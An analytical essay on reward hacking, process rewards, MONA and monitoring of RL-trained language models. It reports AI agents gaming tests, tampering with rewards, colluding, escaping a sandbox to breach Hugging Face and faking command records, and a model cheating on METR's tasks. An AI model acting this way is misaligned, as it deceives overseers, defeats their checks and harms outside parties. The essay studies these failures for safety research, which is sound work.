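Both descriptions fit AlphaZero. It plans towards the result that earns the reward, and it drops habits like capturing pieces when they don't help. But its search considers only legal moves, and no legal move changes how the game is scored. Winning and getting credit for a win therefore never conflict, so its play can't show which one it would pursue if they did.

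An agent in the real world might face that choice. In the discussion of the essay, Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it could also foresee the reward, and would normally pursue it. Turner replied that people noticed the pull of vices and learned to avoid them long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits. His reply shows that an agent can foresee a reward and still refuse it, but gives no reason to think that most agents would.

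The training algorithm doesn't determine what a policy aims at either. A policy trained with PPO may learn to plan, as language models do when they write out their reasoning, and its plans may or may not be aimed at getting a high score.

### Policies that know about training

In 2022, Turner also argued that a policy would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could have learned what reward was. By the time it had learned this, other aims would already guide it. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models. They learn about reinforcement learning and reward during pretraining, when they are trained to predict text, so they can reason about reward from the first step of reinforcement learning. If such reasoning leads to a high score, training can strengthen it.

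He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. One further reason is that pretraining text often portrays advanced AI systems as obsessed with reward, and a model that takes itself to be such a system may behave that way. Another is that developers could probably produce a reward-seeker on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to be one. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one by itself. To prove him wrong, researchers would have to find a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and chooses reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in varied situations. This behaviour would also have to come from ordinary training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it.

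A policy that has its own aims and knows it is being trained could also pursue a high score only to keep training from changing those aims. It would be like a prisoner whose captors alter his brain each time he gives a wrong answer. If he can see the answer key, he will copy from it to avoid the surgery, although he cares nothing for his marks. His captors would see excellent results but learn very little about what he will do when the tests stop.

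### Reasoning and the computation behind it

Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the network may change in any way that achieves this. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he corrected the essay in November 2022 because this is not generally true of policy gradients. In the CoinRun calculation, the policy moved right because of the coin, but the reward also strengthened a weight that played no part in the decision.

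The correction affects how to interpret the experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Turner, who suggested the idea and supervised the experiment, considers it a success for his way of thinking about reward. The model's honest answers contained thoughts about special-casing, and training on those answers made it hack more.

Saying that training reinforces the reasons for an action could mean two things. Training certainly makes a written line of reasoning more probable when it is part of a rewarded answer, since the reasoning consists of tokens like any other. It is harder to tell whether training also strengthens the internal computation that originally produced those tokens. The model that wrote the honest answers was responding to a system prompt, but the model that learned from them had no such prompt, so it had to produce the same words for some other reason.

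The experiment is therefore good evidence about written reasoning but only weak evidence about internal computation. Developers may find the evidence about written reasoning more useful, because people and other models can read the reasoning in a training example before the example is used.

### Gaming a task and seeking reward

Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that are both called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to do what a task literally asks. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. Leading language models now often hack their tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to unit tests, and many people have taken this as proof that reward is the target after all. Turner replies that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which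 his essay was not about.

The distinction is real but hard to apply to the repair example, where an agent special-cases the tests. The agent may want the tests to pass or want the score that comes with passing, and both motives lead to exactly the same program.

A model's written reasoning does not always make its motives clear. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase it has read about AI systems. It may also want the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

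Tampering with the reward is a clearer test, since it does nothing for the task. Researchers at Anthropic trained versions of the company's Claude model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, ending with a chance to edit the program that computed its reward. The model did so in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner sees this as support for his prediction, and it is some support, but an agent could care a great deal about reward and still not tamper if it had learned that tampering is forbidden or likely to fail. The few trials that did end in tampering are also a warning.

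Models that hack their rewards may also become misaligned more generally, a claim for which Wong and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Those models would have learned from bad outcomes that training rewarded, whereas the honest programs given to GPT-4o-mini had nothing wrong with them.

### Agents that studied their scorer

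The most detailed record of AI systems thinking about how they are scored comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

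The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the benchmark's creators, some 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents assigned these programs began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

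Wong and colleagues write that the agents broke in to retrieve the benchmark's answer key. Wijk and colleagues, who had around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked. This second account is more convincing because the agents already had the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the flag for any task.

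The agents held back because they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked. They also tried to replace the programs they had to break into, and developed ways to fake the record of their own commands. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so a copied flag would have passed.

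This is strong evidence that some current systems reason at length about how they will be scored and go to great trouble to influence it. Their behaviour goes well beyond hard-coding the answers to a few tests. The agents planned around a check that did not exist, so they were not just repeating actions that had once earned a reward.

This does not make the agents reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so they never had to choose between completing the task and getting credit for it. Some also risked their own scores on experiments to gain information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have little reason to do that, though recruiters often looked for agents with little to lose, such as those who thought the scorer would reject them anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack because they thought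 the information would be widely useful and they tended to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, which might explain this tendency.

The agents made surprisingly little effort to hide their reasoning, although a scorer that read it would have caught them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents that hiding it was unnecessary, because OpenAI tries to avoid scoring its models' private reasoning. If so, the agents had learned which parts of their behaviour affect the score. But the investigators offer this only as a guess, and say the agents may instead have picked up the idea from the benchmark's paper.

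The investigation had other limits. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR had earlier called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced such misbehaviour, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The transcripts show how the agents reasoned about their scorer, but not which rewards, if any, led them to reason that way.

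## Scoring steps instead of results

An outcome reward is a score for the final result. It does not show which actions deserve the credit, so developers often use process rewards as well. These score each step towards the result, such as one line of a proof or one command from a coding agent. A process reward model is a learned model that predicts these step scores.

Step scores could solve several of the problems described so far, depending on what counts as a good step. They could penalise an agent for special-casing the tests even when every test passes, and give credit for sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

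### Three meanings of a good step

A developer may call a step good because it is correct, because it makes success more likely, or because an overseer (a person or model that judges the policy's actions) approves of it. In the table, s and s′ are the situations before and after step a. V is the policy's actual chance of success, and V_o is the overseer's estimate of that chance.

| Meaning | Score for the step |
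|---|---|
| The step is correct | 1 if a is valid given s, otherwise 0 |
| The step makes success more likely | V(s′) − V(s) |
| The overseer approves of the step | V_o(s′) − V_o(s) |

Suppose a model is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and has a 50% chance of getting the answer right. It writes: "Pair them up: 1 + 100 = 100, and there are 50 pairs." The sum should be 101, so the step scores 0 for correctness. But pairing is a better method than adding the numbers one by one, and the model usually corrects the slip later. Its chance of success rises to 75%, so the step scores +0.25 for progress. An overseer who expects the slip to carry through to the answer puts the chance of success at zero and scores the step −0.5. A true but useless remark, such as "100 is an even number", scores 1 for correctness and 0 on both measures of progress.

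Developers often don't distinguish between these meanings. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a process reward model as one that predicts whether each step is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. But according to *MM-PRM* (2025), human labels for correctness are expensive, so many developers have a model finish the solution several times from each step and use the share of right answers as the label. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) describes using eight continuations per step, which can give that share a standard error of up to 18 percentage points.

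This method estimates V(s′), which also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes, so more incorrect steps get high labels. Adding up these labels favours long solutions, because ten steps at 0.7 total 7, while three steps at 0.9 total 2.7. Adding up the changes, V(s′) − V(s), avoids this because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final result minus the chance of success at the start. This makes it a form of potential-based shaping.

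### Early comparisons in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on school-level problems. Outcome rewards produced about as many right answers as process rewards and needed fewer labels. Sound reasoning required process rewards, or a learned reward model that imitated them. Their best methods cut the rate of wrong answers from 16.8%, the previous record, to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. They recommend outcome rewards where the result can be tested reliably and completely, and process rewards elsewhere.

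In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They had a policy write many solutions to each competition problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when an outcome reward model did the scoring.

Those two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which a large process reward model supplied both step and outcome labels. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking final answers. The researchers say the main weakness of checking answers is that it accepts wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer.

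These experiments tested how well a reward model picks among finished solutions, which can differ a lot from how well it works for training a policy. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on learned process reward models can exploit flaws in the models' scores.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the policy's steps whose calculations matched a reference solution. The policy answered 63.7% of school-level problems correctly with this reward and 53.8% with an outcome reward. The gain is large, but the process reward also contained much more information about each problem.

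On 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before training, although the paper's abstract claims that process rewards improved the reasoning too. The process-trained model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions. A reward made up of 90% process and 10% outcome gave 61.1% right answers and 60% sound solutions. These figures are rough with so few questions, but they suggest that matching individual calculations can reward steps that do not fit together.

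### When step scores keep the best actions

A developer who trusts the outcome reward would like step scores to speed up learning without changing which actions are best. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state when this happens. Let h be the history of an attempt so far. Q_out(h, a) is the expected outcome reward if the policy takes action a and then does as well as possible on that reward. Q_proc(h, a) is the same for the total process reward. Every policy that maximises process reward also maximises outcome reward if and only if, at every history h,

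{actions with the highest Q_proc(h, a)} ⊆ {actions with the highest Q_out(h, a)}

Any action that is best for the process reward must also be best for the outcome reward, but the two rewards can otherwise differ by any amount. A tie for the highest process value can break this condition, because a policy may pick either action even if only one is best for the outcome reward.

For example, an agent has to say whether two files have the same setting, which is equally likely to be on or off in each file. A right answer scores 1, and reading a file subtracts 0.1 from the score. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, while reading both files scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the best first action is to read a file.

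Suppose the process reward for a step is the immediate rise in the chance of a right answer, minus a penalty for taking the step. Reading the first file doesn't help determine whether the two files match, so that step scores −0.1, while guessing scores 0. If training credits each step only with its own score, the policy learns to guess.

Giving a step credit for later scores can fix this. Reading the second file raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 100%, so that step scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If a score one step later counts γ times as much, reading the first file is worth −0.1 + 0.4γ, which beats guessing when γ is above 0.25.

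Wu and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in trained models. Their agents chose among tools that gave noisy evidence about a hidden target, in tasks small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy exactly. Agents trained on outcome reward made choices close to that policy's. Those trained on one-step scores behaved more like a rule that considers only the immediate benefit of the next query. As γ rose, the agents' choices moved from the short-sighted rule towards the best policy, with the crossover between 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the condition disappeared from the test histories between 0.90 and 0.95. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step scores when given descriptions of the tools in ordinary language.

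The researchers also prove that the best actions stay best if every process value differs from its matching outcome value by less than half the gap between the best outcome value and the next best. At the start of the settings example that gap is 0.3, so errors below 0.15 would be harmless. Their experiments used hand-written scorers, so they do not show how often a learned process reward model stays within this limit.

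Scores for correctness can easily break the condition, since a policy that earns a point for every correct step can raise its score by adding true but useless remarks. But keeping the outcome-optimal actions is only desirable if the outcome reward is right. In the repair example, a process reward that satisfied the condition would leave special-casing as the best action. To discourage special-casing, the step scores have to change which action is best, so the result depends on their accuracy.

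### An exact checker and seven flawed ones

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program can compute the true process reward. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the target. A language model must state the decision and cite the features that explain it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can find every minimal reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that settles the decision but would no longer do so if any one were removed.

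Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest figure. The exact reward is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for a wrong decision or too many words.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps and tested it on unseen sets of rules. With the exact reward, its true reward on these rules rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. With a reward only for the right decision, it ended at 0.714. The model nearly always output the right decision, so all its attempts at a problem usually got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

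This comparison favours process rewards because it measures the quality of the reasons, which a reward for decisions does not score. The outcome-only result also comes from a single run. That run still shows how an outcome reward can stop improving the policy once the results are right, even if the reasons are still poor.

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained the model on flawed checkers, including the decision-only one. They measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They measured the judge after training, using a different set of explanations, and every other checker before training.

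| Checker | Prefers the worse explanation | True reward after training | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 | improvement |
| Decision only | 50% | 0.714 | learning stops |
| Tests whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 | exploited |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.692 | exploited |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678 and 0.648 | weak signal |
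| Confuses related features | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 | little harm |
| Lacks one access rule | 2–4% | 0.875 and 0.840 | little harm |
| Language model as judge | 9% | 0.865 | little harm |

The model exploited the two checkers that do not penalise irrelevant features by padding its explanations. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason for a decision. Citing exactly those three earns a true reward of 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers precision to 3/8 and the true reward to 0.55. But the longer list still settles the decision and contains all three features that matter, so both checkers give it the full score. When the model trained on the checker that tests whether the cited features settle the decision, the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other.

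Random misreadings also did a lot of damage, but the model could not learn a consistent trick from them. The checker that lacked a rule scored many explanations far too low but still ranked them almost correctly, and training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward.

The researchers call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average. After allowing for steps that gave no learning signal, they found that optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same rate of ranking errors. They fitted this pattern after the original runs, and its size is uncertain. In ten further runs with different software and two different models, the checker that tests whether the features settle the decision always did some damage, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. None of the possible causes they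 tested accounts for the difference.

Even the exact reward can favour padding. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, so it rarely missed one that mattered, and on those policies the loss of precision lowered its score only slightly.

### Learning to check steps from results alone

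A model can also learn to judge steps without being given step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to check other models' solutions. The checker reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't depend directly on the step labels. But reasoning that finds a real mistake is more likely to lead to the right verdict, so training tends to reinforce it.

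The researchers tested this on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Training on about 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised one small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. Another model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7, while training it on labels from sampled continuations gave only 61.7. In a shorter test, step checking improved by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by only 0.7 without it.

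The gains were smaller in agent tasks, where the model that had improved by 25 points in mathematics went from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first mistake. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they omit an action, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

They support this with a lower bound, measured in bits, on how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are valid:

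information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the solution is right, R is what the model has worked out before it starts to write, and Y is the true step labels. H measures uncertainty, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to an error rate of P_e. Suppose the model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about D and ends with a 10% error rate, which corresponds to 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about D, R must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the labels. If it would leave 0.6 bits, as it might in an agent task, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that R contains any information about them.

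Models can also learn a shortcut. One model's verdicts improved quickly, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. The experiment trained checkers, so it does not show that a policy rewarded for results learns to take better steps.

### Approval instead of later rewards

Even when every step is scored accurately, a policy can still take a step because it makes a later score easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps that are each necessary but insufficient alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how training assigns credit.

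In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action a_t that maximises

r(s_t, a_t) + expected sum of later rewards

With MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing the action's results, and no reward from a later step counts towards it.

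A good forecast can replace the missing later rewards. In the settings example, an overseer who knows that the agent has to read both files can assign an approval of 0.4 to reading the first one. The step then scores −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which beats guessing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy.

### Three experiments with MONA

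The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the third used a simple grid.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | writes tests that are easy to pass, and poor programs | lower measured score, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | hides clues to nationality in the summary | decides without using nationality |
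| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | blocks the camera, then pushes in both boxes | pushes in one box |

In the programming task, a language model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. The program then earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, this reward also reinforced the earlier choice of easy tests. MONA prevented that, and the resulting programs did better on separate, high-quality tests in ten repeated runs.

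In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained policy still learned to pass nationality on indirectly, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this policy's decisions became much less accurate, which shows that it was using nationality. The change did not affect MONA's policy, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

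In the grid task, each box in the hole earned a reward of 1, and the task ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent could therefore earn a second reward by blocking the camera. The approval came from the values of a policy that did not cheat. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed some credit for later rewards to perform well, but for a range of such credit it still performed well without blocking the camera.

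In the two language tasks, both methods used the same step scores, so scoring steps was not enough to prevent hacking. Hacking depended on whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. These small tasks were designed to make hacking possible, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would help in practice.

### Why approval must not use results

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the measured result of letting a second, frozen model make the decision. The hacking returned, because the policy learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model's decisions.

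This rules out the popular method of scoring each step by sampling continuations from it, because those scores measure whether a step leads to a high reward, whether or not anyone understands why. It also conflicts with showing judges a simulated result before they give feedback, which Liang and colleagues did to stop a shop's chatbot from raising false hopes. Hindsight helps when a single reply misleads the judge, but it can also reward a hidden plan whose measured result looks good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep judges' feedback based on foresight and to deal with misleading replies in other ways.

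### The cost in performance

A policy trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward directly. This is a loss of real performance if the measure is right, but may be an improvement if the measure is wrong, as in the programming task.

The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so MONA would have discouraged it.

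The policy can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A is the expected future reward when an expert takes over after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every situation. The policy can improve on the expert's choice at each step, but the expert's foresight limits which improvements the policy finds.

MONA's developers do not recommend it for the systems of 2025 and suggest more monitoring instead. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to study how a scorer worked. Nobody has shown that training rewarded such plans, but the incident weakens the case for saving MONA for systems in the distant future.

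### Does approval keep a policy within its overseer's understanding?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that it does, for roughly these reasons:

1. Training reinforces an action only through its immediate reward and its approval.
2. The overseer approves of an action only if they can see why it would help.
3. The first step of a plan that the overseer cannot follow therefore gains nothing from the plan's later success.
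4. Such a step usually has a cost, so training favours simpler actions that the overseer does understand.

The second premise is the weakest, because overseers can wrongly think they understand a step. In an invented example, a coding agent chooses among four first steps, all with an immediate reward of zero. MONA therefore favours the step with the highest forecast, while ordinary training favours the one with the highest measured result.

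| First step | Overseer's forecast | Measured result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a standard repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Restructure the program in an unfamiliar way | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Remove a check that looks redundant but is needed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alter a shared library so that later tests always pass | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can choose only between the standard repair and the unfamiliar restructuring, MONA trains it to favour the repair, which is worth 0.3 less in true value. The overseer cannot see that the restructuring is better, so the policy does not learn to choose it. This loss follows from the argument, and a developer may accept it in exchange for safety.

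When the policy can either make the standard repair or remove the check, MONA leads it to remove the check, because that looks sensible to the overseer. This loses 0.2 in true value. Ordinary training would have avoided the mistake, because the damage shows up in the measured result. MONA does better only when the alternative to the standard repair is altering the library. The overseer sees no good reason to alter it, so the policy makes the standard repair, while ordinary training leads the policy to alter the library and produce nothing of value.

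MONA therefore limits a policy to steps that its overseer expects to work, which can include steps the overseer has misunderstood. It can also still reward the policy for making each step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the policy could explain its action before the overseer evaluates it, but acknowledge that this may make single-step hacking more likely. Special-casing the tests is also a single step with an immediate reward, so MONA prevents it only if the overseer reads the code and disapproves strongly enough.

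Dividing a task into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and warn that for a much more capable system the step may have to be very short. They also do not guarantee that the policy will avoid multi-step hacks. A step that earns approval for good reasons may happen to make a later hack possible, and a model may pursue a hack because of something it learned before this training began.

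## Using scores and monitors to oversee a policy

However a developer trains a policy, someone has to decide whether to trust it. The evidence is usually test scores and alerts from monitors, which are models or probes that flag unwanted behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

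### What a high score supports

An overseer who sees a high score might conclude that the outcome was good, that the policy's actions were acceptable, or that the policy will act acceptably in other situations, but each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false despite a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was good | a check of what the score leaves out, such as new tests or a reading of the code | the program special-cases the tests |
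| The actions were acceptable | a full record of the attempt that the policy cannot alter | the agent repairs the program but deletes someone else's files on the way |
| The policy will act acceptably elsewhere | its behaviour in many varied situations, including some it does not recognise as tests | the policy behaves well only when it expects someone to check |

Even for the first claim, the strength of the evidence depends on the policy being scored. In the repair example, if the policy special-cases 10% of the time, 84% of the programs that pass are real repairs. After training with a weak KL penalty, it special-cases 86% of the time, and only 9% of passing programs are real repairs. The average score has risen, but a pass is now much weaker evidence of a repair.

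The third claim is the hardest to support. If 300 test runs are a fair sample of real use and contain no unacceptable action, an overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate of unacceptable runs is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 unacceptable runs in 100,000.

Tests run before deployment don't always show how a policy will behave in use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole trajectories. A policy may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and OpenAI researchers write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

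### One set of runs and three time horizons

A measurement from June 2026 shows how much a score can depend on which claim it is meant to support. METR (2026) used its standard set of software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

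METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these runs.

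| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model attempts tasks of three lengths, ten times each.

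| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating = failure | Success rate, cheating left out | Success rate, cheating = success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The success rate falls to 50% on 4-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure, and on 16-hour tasks if the cheating runs are left out. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so the time horizon is longer than the longest task. Most of the cheating happens on the longest tasks, which also determine where the rate falls to 50%. With the cheating runs left out, the 16-hour result depends on just two attempts. METR had the same difficulty, because discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

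Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. This can underestimate its ability, since the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Excluding runs with cheating gives a fair estimate of honest ability only if the model is no more likely to cheat on tasks it cannot solve than on tasks it can, which seems doubtful. All three figures depend on detection, because undetected cheating counts as success under each method.

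METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

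### Monitors that report and monitors that train

METR used its cheating detector only to interpret the results. A developer can also put a monitor's verdict into the reward. If m is 1 when the monitor flags an attempt and 0 otherwise, the policy then trains on

reward = score − λ · m

where λ is the size of the penalty. For a monitor that only reports, λ is zero. It can still lead people to act, but training gives the policy no direct credit for avoiding it.

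OpenAI has built a large reporting system of this kind, which Business Today describes in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full transcript. If the system finds evidence of a serious problem, it alerts people who can intervene. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new attack, since OpenAI already knew about this one. But in September 2026, the system flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

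Developers can act on a monitor's warning without including it in the reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes rules under which OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Halting the process limits the damage without training the policy to avoid future alerts.

Reporting monitors can still influence which policy a developer ends up with, even though they never affect a reward. Suppose that of 100 training runs, 80 produce a policy that misbehaves and triggers an alert, 10 produce one that misbehaves unnoticed, and 10 produce one that behaves well. A developer who repeats training until there are no alerts has a 50% chance of getting a policy that misbehaves. The monitor has helped, because without it the chance would be 90%. But the chance of undetected misbehaviour has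 risen from 10% to 50%.

### Real monitors against simulated ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda studied what happens when the verdict does enter the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks in which it learns to hack without being told to. In the programming task described earlier, the policy can overwrite the tests. The medical task gives half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The third task is to write short biographies, and its reward weights detail twice as heavily as correctness, so the policy learns to invent facts. They ran every condition ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

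Most of the experiments used the programming task. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and the standard penalty for a flag was 3. One monitor was a much larger language model acting as a judge, and another was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. Most runs still ended in hacking when flags from either monitor were penalized.

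The researchers compared real monitors with simulated ones, which they made by flipping some of the true labels at random, so the errors contained no pattern for a policy to exploit. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving what the policy learned about programming.

Wong and colleagues explain part of the result by comparing expected rewards. By the time hacking typically starts to spread, an honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

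hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same calculation is instructive for other monitors.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| Language-model judge, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
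| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.4 | 0.65 |

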